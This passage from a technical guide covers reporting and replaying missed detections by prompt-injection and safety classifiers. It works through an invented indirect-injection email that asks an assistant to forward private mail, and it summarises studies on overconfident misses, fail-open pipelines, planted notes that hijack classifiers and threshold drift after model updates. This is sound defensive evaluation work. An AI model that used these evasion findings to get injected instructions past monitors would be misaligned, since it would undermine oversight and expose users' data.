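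The version of the host model behind the classifier matters because it determines whether the attack would have worked and sometimes what the classifier had to judge. For example, OpenAI's injection guardrail judges the tool calls that an agent proposes, and a different host model may propose a different call in response to the same email, or none. To replay the guardrail's decision, the operator should store the proposed call rather than rely on the model to produce it again.

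If the classifier is a general-purpose language model, its instructions are as important to record as its version. Braintrust's *How to detect and test for prompt injection in production LLM apps* (2026) describes such a detector, which classified 27 of 30 test prompts correctly. It missed two requests for biased answers and wrongly flagged a controversial question. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, rewrote the instructions to cover these cases, and the detector then got 29 right. The improvement is weak evidence that the new instructions work better, because two results in 30 could also change through variation in the model's outputs. But without the old instructions, nobody could check whether the earlier misses came from the model or from how the instructions defined an attack.

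A guardrail's settings can determine how much explanation the log contains. OpenAI's guardrail can return a description of the action and the evidence for its verdict, but this option is off by default because it slows the guardrail down. OpenAI found that turning it off cut the median response time by 40% on average without hurting detection. The log of a live miss will therefore usually lack an explanation. The operator can turn the option on during the replay, but only after a rerun with the original settings, because asking a language model to explain its verdict may change its score.

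### Score, direction and threshold

Services disagree on whether a high score is good or bad news. OpenAI's guardrail and Cloudflare's injection detector both assign a number to text that may contain an attack, but the numbers run in opposite directions, as Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* makes clear:

| | OpenAI's guardrail | Cloudflare's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.0 to 1.0 | 1 to 99 |
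| Likely attack | High score | Low score (1 to 19 is the highest-risk band) |
| Example of a rule | Flag at 0.7 or above | Flag below 20 |
| To catch more attacks | Lower the threshold | Raise the threshold |

A score of 0.08 from OpenAI's guardrail means that an attack is unlikely, while a score of 8 from Cloudflare's detector means that an attack is very likely. If the records don't state whether a higher score means an attack is more or less likely, an analyst who combines them and sorts by score to find the most confident misses will find Cloudflare's clearest detections next to OpenAI's worst misses. Raising the threshold would also make Cloudflare's detector stricter and OpenAI's guardrail more lenient.

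Subtracting Cloudflare's score from 100 reverses its direction but doesn't put the two services' scores on the same scale, so the report should keep the original number. It should also state how the system treats a score exactly on the threshold. Cloudflare's example rule passes a score of exactly 20, whereas the email company's detector flags one of exactly 0.50.

Some services return a confidence band instead of a number. AWS's *apply_guardrail* lists the bands as none, low, medium and high. A newer edition of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three settings operators can choose from, which flag content with a high likelihood of violation, medium and above, or low and above. In both cases the report needs to include the band and the setting. If an attack was rated medium and the operator had set the filter to high only, a stricter setting would have caught it.

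A score of zero can mean that the classifier did not check the input for that category. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for 13 categories, seven of which apply only to text. If a user submits an image alone, those seven scores are zero whatever the image contains. The service also lists which types of input each score applies to, and the report should include this list with the scores.

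When recording a score in a bypass report, it is enough to copy the number, its direction, the threshold and the decision. The decision needs its own field because a service such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields may detect an attack without blocking it. The next section covers what can be learned from a score about the cause of a miss.

### Labels, tries and sessions

A report should state what the classifier ought to have done. In OpenAI's format for testing its guardrails, each case has an identifier, the text, and a true or false value for whether each guardrail should react. This is enough to rerun the case automatically, but a reviewer who disagrees with a value can't see the reasoning behind it. A written reason that cites the policy solves this. If the report says "asks the assistant to forward mail, which the user did not request" instead of just "attack", someone else can check that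 claim against the email.

A bypass report records the attack pattern and the harm category separately, because two attackers may hide instructions in emails in the same way but want different things, such as private mail or a payment. The reporter's view of the pattern and any guess about the cause are provisional. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders could know whether training data or a system prompt had caused a flaw in a closed system.

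A report should split "number of tries" into how many different texts the reporter tried and how often the successful one got through when sent again. Suppose a classifier's verdicts vary from run to run and it passes any given attack 1% of the time by chance. Someone who sends 200 different attacks then has an 87% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the report omits the other 199, that pass looks like a reliable bypass, although the same text would usually fail on a second attempt.

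The session identifier and the time, which needs a time zone, let the operator match the report to its logs. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for automatically generated session links as an alternative to having reporters type an identifier by hand.

An outside reporter usually knows the input, the product, the time, how many tries they made and why they consider the text harmful. The operator has to add the score, the threshold, the exact versions, the system prompt and the span of text the classifier received. Neither should guess, and the security researchers in the consultation asked for an "unknown" option because requiring a model name leads reporters to enter wrong ones.

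The operator may also need the reporter to supply the prompt. Cloudflare recommends logging prompts alongside their scores while an operator tunes the threshold, but a company that logs only scores, perhaps for privacy reasons, will have no input to replay.

### One complete record

This is an invented record for the low-scoring attack in the email company's audit. The email text is a harmless placeholder. The right-hand column shows whether an outsider could have supplied each entry.

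| Field | Entry | Could an outsider supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| How found | Random audit of passed emails; stands for 495 emails | No |
| Input | "[Placeholder: invoice reminder]"; original file in restricted storage, UTF-8 encoding, hash attached | Yes, with the original file |
| Conversation history | None; the detector scores each email alone | No |
| Span seen | All 1,340 tokens, in windows 1–512, 513–1,024 and 1,025–1,340; hidden instruction at 1,101–1,140 | No |
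| Classifier version | Email detector 2.3 | No |
| Host model version | Assistant release of 1 September 2026 | Product name only |
| Policy version | 1.4 | Only if the company publishes it |
| System prompt and settings | Detector has no prompt; software converts HTML to plain text first; assistant uses prompt 12 | No |
| Score and direction | 0.08, the highest of three windows (0.03, 0.02, 0.08); higher means more likely harmful | No |
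| Threshold | 0.50; detector flags at or above it | No |
| Decision and run status | Passed; all three windows scored, no errors | No |
| Model's response | Summarised the invoice; sent nothing | Only the recipient could |
| Expected label and reason | Attack: asks the assistant to forward mail, which the user did not request | Yes |
| Attack pattern | Indirect prompt injection (provisional) | As a guess |
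| Harm category | Disclosure of private mail | Yes |
| Tries and successes | 1 email received, 1 passed | Own tries only |
| Time and session | 14 September 2026, 09:42 UTC; session 4471 | Time, and session if the product displays it |

The assistant did not obey the email, so a company that recorded only incidents would have no such record.

### Replaying the miss

The company should replay the email on an isolated copy of the system with the mail tools switched off. Otherwise the assistant might follow the hidden instruction this time and forward real messages.

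**Exact rerun.** The company loads detector 2.3, then converts the stored file and splits it into windows as before. The scores are again 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08. A clearly different result would suggest that the record is missing something, such as a change in how the software converts HTML. The company then tries its newest version, 2.4. If that version flags the email, the miss still counts for the period of the audit, but the company has already fixed it.

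Outsiders often can't do this step. Longpre and colleagues note that users of hosted software can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may no longer be reproducible after the provider fixes it. In that case, failing to reproduce the flaw today is not evidence that the report was wrong.

**Repeated runs.** The email detector gives the same score every time, so a few reruns are enough. A language model used as a classifier may score the same email differently from run to run. If it passes the email in 14 of 20 runs, its pass rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 46% to 88%. The report should include both the number of passes and the number of runs, because "reproduced" alone could mean anything from 1 run in 20 to all of them.

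Even if the classifier flags the email in all 20 runs, the email may still get past it sometimes. An attack with a 5% pass rate would be flagged 20 times in a row 36% of the time. An attacker who sent it to 20 employees would have a 64% chance of getting it past the classifier at least once.

**Shortening to a minimal case.** The company removes parts of the email and reruns the detector to find out which part it fails to recognise. Programmers do the same with an input that crashes a program, where the failure is obvious. But the detector will also pass an email if the attack itself has been deleted, so each shorter version must both pass the detector and still be something a reviewer would label an attack.

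In the example, the hidden instruction is 40 tokens long and scores 0.11 on its own, so the rest of the email is not needed to explain the miss. Removing another ten tokens lowers the score to 0.04, but the remaining text is harmless because it no longer contains an instruction for the assistant. The 40-token version is therefore the minimal case.

The company should also keep the original email. The minimal case helps with diagnosis, but it skips the HTML conversion and the splitting into windows, and a later fault in either step could let the full email through again.

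**Second labelling.** Another reviewer labels the email without seeing the score or the first reviewer's verdict. If each reviewer wrongly marks one harmless email in 2,000 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly mark the same email once in 4 million harmless emails. Real errors are not independent, since the same ambiguous wording tends to mislead both reviewers. Comparing their written reasons helps because it can show that they agree on the label but not on what the email does. For example, the first reviewer may object to a request to forward mail and the second to a suspicious link.

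### Sorting the result

After the replay, the company can place the report in one of five groups.

| Result | What the replay found | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| True miss | The classifier received the whole attack and passed it, and the reviewers agree on the label | Counts it in the FNR and looks for the cause |
| Policy dispute | The reviewers agree on what the text does but not on whether the policy forbids it | Asks whoever owns the policy to decide |
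| Wrong label | The policy is clear and the text is harmless under it | Corrects the label and the estimate |
| Pipeline fault | The classifier failed to run or received only part of the attack, or the software misread its output | Repairs the software and counts the case separately |
| Not reproducible | The reruns did not repeat the result, or a missing field prevented an exact rerun | Keeps the report and notes what is missing |

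The invoice email is a true miss. Version 2.3 received all 1,340 tokens and passed them, and the second reviewer gave the same label for the same reason.

The other four groups matter because of the weights in the audit. The low-scoring invoice email alone accounts for 495 of the estimated misses, while each attack near the threshold accounts for only 10. The company should therefore spend more time replaying that email than any of the other 30 attacks.

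#### Policy disputes and wrong labels

Suppose a supplier's standard footer asks any AI assistant to include a confidentiality notice in its summaries. Under a literal reading of the company's policy, the footer is an attack, because no user asked for the notice. Most employees would probably disagree, and a second reviewer might too. More replays can't resolve such a disagreement, because both reviewers agree on what the footer does.

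Whoever owns the policy needs to decide how to classify the disputed cases, and the company needs to add that decision to a new version of the policy. Until then, the company can report the false negative rate (FNR) both with and without those cases. If it counts them as misses without saying so, a team that retrains the detector may train it to block every email from that supplier.

The reviewer made a plain mistake if they overlooked the policy's exception for such notices or used an older policy. The policy version in the record makes it possible to tell these mistakes from a real dispute.

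A policy choice can look like a technical fix. The dataset in Braintrust's test labelled the two requests for biased answers as attacks, so Braintrust changed the detector's instructions to match. Another company could reasonably decide to allow requests for one-sided answers and correct the labels instead. Either change would improve the detector's score on the test.

#### Pipeline faults

When a classifier fails to run, the software around it often treats the input as having passed. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if one of the company's guardrails fails to run, for instance because of an invalid model name, the software by default reports that the guardrail was not triggered and lets the request continue. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, though it protects the service's availability rather than its security. In the stricter mode, the software raises an error instead.

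With the default, which lets a request continue when the check fails, one typing mistake in the settings could produce thousands of apparent misses even though the classifier never ran. Mend's *Error handling* describes guardrail software that has the same default but records the failure as "execution_failed", in an entry separate from the safety verdict. An investigator can then tell a failed check from a pass without rerunning anything.

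A classifier can also return an answer that the software can't read. Braintrust's sample detector should reply with 0 for legitimate or 1 for an attack. If it replies with anything else, the code logs the invalid reply and records 0. Braintrust warns that this may turn a classifier failure into a missed attack, and suggests retrying, blocking or sending such cases for review.

This habit would distort the email company's audit. If its software wrote 0 whenever the detector timed out, all the unscreened emails would land in the low-score group. An attack that reviewers found there might be one the detector had never screened, rather than one it had scored too low. If the invoice email were such a case, the estimated total of attacks that reached the assistant would still be 795, but only 300 would be the detector's own misses. The other 495 would be attacks that no detector had screened. For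 those, the company would have to repair the timeout, since retraining the detector would not help.

Several services report whether a check ran, which an operator needs to know to avoid this confusion. Google Cloud's *PiAndJailbreakFilterResult* has a field for whether the injection filter ran successfully, and it can include a message explaining why the filter was skipped. OpenAI's moderation service returns an error in place of the scores if a check can't finish. The operator still has to save these entries. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's Vertex platform can skip Model Armor and continue if the filter is unavailable, so an answer without a block signal may not have been screened.

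Truncation needs one more test, because a fault in the pipeline can hide a true miss. Suppose the detector had received only the first 1,024 tokens of the invoice email, and the instruction came after that point. The company should fix the truncation and run the full email again. If the detector flags it, the truncation explains the miss. If the detector still passes it, the detector has a problem too, and fixing the truncation alone would not stop the attack.

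#### Reports that nobody can reproduce

"Not reproducible" should describe the replay, including the number of runs and the versions tried. If the classifier flags the input in all twenty reruns on the original version, that is moderate evidence that the attack rarely gets through, but the same result on a newer version is no evidence about the original. If the report doesn't include the exact input, the attack hasn't been tested.

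Such reports are worth keeping because a later report may supply what is missing. If an outsider describes an invoice email that got through in September but no longer has the file, the company can't replay it. If the audit later finds a similar email from the same week, the company can replay that one, and may be able to link the two through the session logs.

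## Reading the confidence score of a miss

The replay confirmed that the detector gave the invoice email a score of 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.50. The company now has to work out whether a lower threshold would have caught the attack without flagging too many harmless emails, or whether the detector itself needs to change. It can't tell from this score alone, because the answer depends on how many harmless emails score 0.08 or higher.

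### Threshold failures and ranking failures

In a threshold failure, the missed attacks score higher than nearly all harmless inputs, but the threshold is too high to catch them. In a ranking failure, the attacks score no higher than harmless inputs, so no threshold can separate the two.

The detector's 30 misses on the labelled test include both kinds. Six of them score between 0.30 and 0.50, with an average of 0.40. The other 24 average 0.02. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 recovers the six:

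| Threshold | Attacks missed | FNR | Harmless emails flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 of 200 | 15% | 36 of 1,800 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 24 of 200 | 12% | 90 of 1,800 | 5% |

Catching six more attacks adds 54 false alarms, or nine for each attack. The ratio is higher in live mail, where attacks are rarer. Flagging the audit's 10,000 near-threshold emails would catch an estimated 300 attacks and cut the estimated FNR from 40% to 25%, but it would add about 9,700 false alarms, or 32 for each attack. If that would block too many legitimate emails, the company could send the near-threshold emails to a slower second check instead.

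Lowering the threshold would not help with the other 24 misses. If half of the 1,800 harmless emails also score 0.02 or more, a threshold low enough to catch a typical miss from this group would flag 900 harmless emails. The company needs a detector that can distinguish these attacks from ordinary mail, which usually requires new training examples or a different model.

The company can sort a single miss in the same way, by calculating the share of harmless emails that score at least as high. This share is the FPR it would have to accept to catch the miss. If 180 of the 1,800 harmless emails score 0.08 or more, catching the invoice email requires an FPR of 10%, five times the current rate. Whether the miss counts as a ranking failure depends on how many false alarms the company can tolerate, so there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of miss.

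The harmless emails in this comparison should resemble the miss. Each window of a long email is another chance for a high score, so comparing the invoice email with one-line messages would understate how many false positives would come with catching it.

AUROC helps identify a ranking failure only if the company calculates it for the right group of attacks. With the scores above, the detector's overall AUROC is about 0.93, even though the 24 low-scoring attacks outscore a random harmless email only about half the time. The overall figure is high because it also includes the 170 attacks that the detector easily catches.

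### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often inputs turn out to be attacks. For example, 30% of the emails that score about 0.30 should be attacks. The email detector is poorly calibrated between 0.30 and 0.50. The 60 test emails in that range have an average score of 0.40, but only six (10%) are attacks.

Like precision, calibration depends on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs. In the test, one email in ten is an attack, but the audit implies that the rate in live mail is about one in 500. A score that was accurate on the test will therefore overstate the risk in live mail.

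The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the inputs into bins by score and measure the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of attacks. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of inputs in it. With three bins (studies normally use more) and invented average scores, the email test looks like this:

| Score | Emails | Attacks | Average score | Share of attacks | Gap |
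|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 1,734 | 24 | 0.03 | 1.4% | 0.016 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 60 | 6 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 and above | 206 | 170 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 0.025 |

ECE = (1,734 × 0.016 + 60 × 0.30 + 206 × 0.025) / 2,000 ≈ 0.025

This error is low for a detector that misses 15% of attacks. Most of the misses are in the lowest bin, which also contains 1,710 harmless emails, so the bin's average score of 0.03 is close to its actual share of attacks.

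Published ECE figures follow two definitions, and a figure under one can't be compared with a figure under the other. The calculation above compares the attack score with the share of attacks. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a 2024 preprint by Liu, Huang and colleagues, instead compares the classifier's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. Under that definition, an email that scores 0.02 counts as a "harmless" verdict with 98% confidence. It goes into the same bin as an email that scores 0.98, and if the classifier is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other, the two errors partly cancel.

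Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models available at the time on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. Even the best averages for expected calibration error (ECE) were above 10%, which they describe as poor calibration. WildGuard's ECE was 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts, although it classified them well.

### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

An operator usually sets the threshold on one collection of examples and then meets attacks of other kinds. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied what happens to the scores in that case, using three public detectors of injected instructions: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021.

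He then kept the thresholds fixed and ran the detectors on five test distributions:

- direct attacks from the same benchmark
- documents with hidden instructions to insert scams or misinformation
- documents with hidden instructions that change how the model answers, for example in another language or in code
- jailbreaks
- harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks

The last set has no attacks, so the FNRs cover four distributions. They range from 1% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on jailbreaks to 97% for the smaller one on hidden instructions that change the answer. The detectors missed between 53% and 84% of attacks even on the benchmark that supplied the thresholds, so much of the problem existed before the attacks changed.

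Biswas also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. He asked it whether a text contained an injection, took the probability of "Yes" against "No" as the score, and set its threshold in the same way. These are the results for the 150 hidden instructions that change the answer:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC | Attacks missed after re-setting the threshold to a 1% FPR |
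|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 judge | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 | Not reported |

The first three detectors have a ranking failure. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 31% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless documents, so flagging at random would have worked better. Resetting the thresholds using the harmless documents raised the FNRs, because the old thresholds had caught some attacks only by flagging too many texts of both kinds. Biswas concludes that these detectors need better training. He traces the failure to what they react to in a text, which the next section covers.

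He considers the judge's problem a pure threshold failure, since its AUROC is high and it flagged almost no harmless documents. This is probably only partly right. He doesn't report how the judge would perform with a re-set threshold, but one of his other results is similar. On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUROC of 0.894, and with a re-set threshold it still missed 68% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The judge would probably also miss more than half at that rate. A lower threshold would catch some of the attacks it missed, but catching most of them would cause considerably more false alarms.

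The test documents were short, with a median of 19 tokens, and came from a single dataset. The detectors may behave differently on ordinary emails, which give an attacker more harmless text to hide an attack in but may also look less unusual to a detector.

#### How a pooled error hides misses

On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 over all inputs, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas notes that the 0.062 would pass a standard calibration audit.

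The composition of the test explains most of the difference. The test has 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored every document 0 would miss all 60 attacks, but its pooled ECE would be 60/838, or 0.072. Prompt-Guard-2's 0.062 is barely better. When the attacks are the 150 hidden instructions that change the answer, the detector that always outputs 0 would have an ECE of 0.162, and both sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 have 0.159.

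Biswas proves that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, these misses add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. Each miss changes the share of attacks in its bin by one divided by the bin's size, and the ECE weights the bin by its size divided by N, so each miss adds at most 1/N. For example, if one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that always outputs 0 has an ECE of 0.001.

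The error on attacks alone has a weakness too, because it can be high even for a perfectly calibrated detector. Every input in that calculation is an attack, so the error is one minus the average score, and a detector that scored everything 1 would have no error. Suppose 30% of emails with a certain footer are attacks. The right score for such an email is 0.30, but each one that is an attack counts as an error of 0.70.

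Neither figure measures how many attacks get through. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the scam and misinformation attacks despite its error of 0.907, because their average score of 0.093 was well above its threshold of 0.004.

#### Severity and its floor

To measure how confident a detector is when it misses an attack, Biswas defines severity, S, as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the attack score. For the email detector:

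S = (6 × 0.60 + 24 × 0.98) / 30 = 0.904

The paper's main finding is that S stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack, while the FNR varied from 1% to 97%. The paper omits S where a detector missed fewer than ten attacks. Biswas describes the misses as near-certain.

But the definition forces most of this result. A detector misses an attack only if p is below the threshold t, so S must be above 1 − t. With thresholds this low, S has almost no room to vary:

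| Detector | Threshold t | S must exceed | Reported S | Average score of misses as a share of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.993 to 0.999 | About 4% to 25% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 to 0.999 | About 25% to 50% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 to 0.996 | About 19% to 48% |

Biswas acknowledges this floor as a limitation, but answers that the misses average between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold, so they cluster near zero instead of just below the threshold. That holds for ProtectAI-v2. But when the larger Prompt-Guard-2 was tested on hidden instructions, its average miss scored about half the threshold, as it would if the scores were spread evenly between zero and the threshold.

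The floor also makes S unreliable for comparing classifiers. With a threshold of 0.50, the email detector's S could have been anywhere from 0.50 to 1, so its 0.904 is not necessarily better than 0.998. Biswas observes that the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 model misses far more attacks than the larger one, with almost the same severity, but the floor left little room for S to differ between them.

A lower S isn't always better, either. If the email company lowers its threshold to 0.30, the detector catches the six borderline attacks, but S rises from 0.904 to 0.98 because only the 24 lowest-scoring misses remain.

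The evidence that doesn't depend on the threshold still holds. Over all 150 hidden instructions that change the answer, both caught and missed, the average score was 0.15 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.003 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.005 for the smaller one. Someone who read either Prompt-Guard-2 average as a probability would put the chance of an attack below 1%. The high FNRs and the failure of re-set thresholds also still hold. The judge's S was 1.000 on every kind of attack, but the published results don't include its threshold, so nobody can tell how much of that value is due to the floor.

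A report would be more informative if it gave, for each miss, the false positive rate (FPR) at which the detector would catch it. This rate has no floor, and it shows directly whether a lower threshold is worth trying.

#### Whether the missed attacks worked

A detector's misses would matter less if most of the missed attacks failed anyway. To test this, Biswas asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the 210 documents with hidden instructions, using prompts that contained no other defence. Qwen2.5-7B followed 41% of the hidden instructions and Qwen2.5-3B followed 43%.

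On the larger model, the attacks that ProtectAI-v2 missed succeeded 38% of the time, and those it caught succeeded 46% of the time. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the figures were 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so there is no evidence that the detectors mainly miss weak attacks, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

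ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that succeeded, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed about 97%. These figures add little to the FNRs. If missed and caught attacks succeed equally often, the share of successful attacks that a detector misses is the same as its FNR.

Biswas's result differs from those of the email contest and Karne's experiment. In the contest, undetected submissions steered the assistant less often than detected ones, while in Karne's experiment the opposite was true. The contestants adapted their emails to the detectors, whereas Biswas used fixed attacks, which may explain part of the difference. His test also counted mild outcomes as successes, such as a summary that contained an emoji because the hidden instruction had asked for one.

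### Overconfident errors

The overconfident error rate is a simpler way to count confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of all test examples that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model, so the rate has no floor that depends on a low threshold.

The overconfident error rate combines misses with false alarms, however. Suppose all 24 of the email detector's lowest-scoring misses are below 0.10 and four harmless emails score above 0.90. The rate is then 28/2,000, or 1.4%. Among attacks alone, the detector confidently misses 24 of 200, or 12%. Someone studying misses should report the rate among attacks, since the combined rate shrinks as the test includes more harmless emails.

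Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. They measured ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches many harmful texts with few false alarms across all thresholds. Some of the averages over their benchmarks were:

| Guard model | Ranking (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 94.1 | 13.8% |
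| WildGuard, 7 billion | 92.7 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | 92.7 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 87.3 | 9.5% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 77.3 | 19.8% |

Of the 13 classifiers, Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking harmful content above harmless content. Llama Guard 3 is noticeably worse at this, but its scores are more reliable as probabilities. An operator who only needs a threshold may prefer Qwen3Guard, while one who wants to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm has reason to choose another classifier.

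Calibration varies widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3% on one set of model responses and 27% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, so operators can't assume that a model's published calibration will hold for their own traffic. Lek and colleagues were also evaluating their own model, and no independent testers took part.

### Low confidence as an alarm

Operators could catch uncertain misses by reviewing every input that the classifier scores with low confidence. For the email detector, reviewing scores between 0.30 and 0.50 would find six of the 30 misses on the test. It would not find the other 24, because they look like confident "harmless" verdicts. Biswas expects this kind of review to fail for the same reason.

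Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested such an alarm on five language models that sorted news articles into four topics, not on safety classifiers. They planted text in the articles to push the model towards a wrong topic, and called it a hijack when the model chose that topic. The alarm went off when the probability of the chosen topic was low.

On four of the five systems, low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from clean ones well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90. The researchers set the alarm to go off for at most 5% of clean articles. On the three systems they reached through an API, the alarm missed between 51% and 70% of the hijacks caused by a plain planted note. On the other two, it missed 87% and 97%.

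The distribution of the scores explains both results. Most clean answers had a top probability close to 1.00, so a hijacked answer at 0.80 was less confident than nearly all of them, which gives a high AUROC. But a few clean answers were much less confident. To flag only 5% of clean articles, the alarm threshold had to be as low as those answers' scores, at about 0.62 to 0.70, so the hijacked answer at 0.80 did not trigger it.

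Across four runs, the alarm missed between 42% and 76% of these hijacks on the three systems, but the exact shares are uncertain because the confidence intervals for single systems were much wider. The result is clearer when the planted note also claimed that its label was certain. The alarm then missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on the same three systems, even though the AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.79.

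Some evidence suggests that guard models have the same problem. Yao and colleagues cite work by Azizi and colleagues on open models used as guardrails. In that work, a rule that sent 5% of clean traffic for review lowered the average share of attacks that got through only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

Asking a second model doesn't necessarily help. Yao and colleagues gave the articles with the more insistent note to a second model, and it chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of the cases where the first had.

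An attacker's words can also move a score in the other direction, depending on the classifier. Biswas added a sentence addressing the classifier to each of about 210 attacks. The Qwen2.5 judge then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed no additional attacks, and each caught more than 100 it had missed before, probably because the sentence resembled the attacks in their training data.

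### Scores that drift after an update

Some safety classifiers are probes, which take as input a host model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Probes add little computation because the host computes its activations anyway. But when the operator replaces the host with a newer release, the probe receives different activations for the same text.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold at an FPR of 1%. They then updated the host and left the probe and the threshold as they were. These are three of their 18 comparisons:

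| Host update | FPR | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | Rose by about 17% | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The update had moved the scores of harmless and harmful prompts in the same direction, so harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones but the old threshold was in the wrong place. A team that checks only AUROC after an update will overlook these threshold failures.

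The 18 comparisons are not a random sample of updates. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of nine, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. An operator who already runs an instruction-tuned model would rarely make such a change. The second group mostly started from instruction-tuned models, and six of its nine thresholds stayed roughly accurate. The groups also differed in prompt format and data, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the type of update.

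Only one of the 18 comparisons involved a large loss of detection, but the increases in FPR can also mislead someone studying misses. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts because it flagged more prompts of every kind. With the threshold re-set to an FPR of 1%, it caught 35.1% of them, slightly fewer than before the update. A team that reran its old misses without re-setting the threshold would wrongly conclude that the update had fixed many of them.

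A team can check for drift without collecting new labels. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated host and estimated the new FPR from the average and spread of the scores. Across the layers tested in the first group, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the FPR back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in that group. The stored prompts need protection because an attacker who slips a few harmful prompts into them can push the new threshold far too high.

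A bypass report for a probe therefore has to treat the host's version as part of the classifier's version. The email company's detector uses only the text, so updating the assistant doesn't change the detector's scores.

### Comparing scores across classifiers

Raw scores from two classifiers are usually not comparable, even if both run from 0 to 1. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same prompts. At those thresholds, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 flags a prompt it scores at 0.01, but ProtectAI-v2 passes a prompt with that score.

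An operator can compare such scores by running both classifiers on the same harmless inputs and replacing each score with the share of those inputs that score at least as high. If 3% of harmless emails score at least as high as the attack on the first detector and 40% do on the second, the first came much closer to catching it. Shire and Kim mention a similar method that Berlin developed for a security detector. The method refits the relationship between scores and FPRs at every release so that a given threshold keeps corresponding to the same FPR.

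Summary figures have their own conditions:

| Figure | What has to match |
|---|---|
| FNR | The attacks, the labels and the FPR |
| AUROC | The attacks and the harmless inputs |
| ECE | The definition, the bins, the inputs and the share of attacks |
| Severity S | The attacks and the threshold, on scores that mean the same thing |

How a classifier produces its score also matters. A guard model built on a language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit. Liu and colleagues explain how to turn the logits of the two label words into a probability:

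p(unsafe) = e^(logit of "unsafe") / (e^(logit of "unsafe") + e^(logit of "safe"))

With logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 5 for "safe", the score is 0.018. The formula ignores all other words, so if the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 1%, "safe" 2% and other words 97%, the score is 0.33, even though the model was unlikely to give either verdict. Some services return only the most probable tokens. Two of the systems that Yao and colleagues tested returned only the top five, and in 12% to 83% of calls at least one of the four topics was missing, so the researchers had to fill in its probability.

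Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because an outsider can't simply interpret the services' scores as probabilities. A bypass report can still include such a score, but an analyst shouldn't use it to calculate an ECE without evidence of what the score means.

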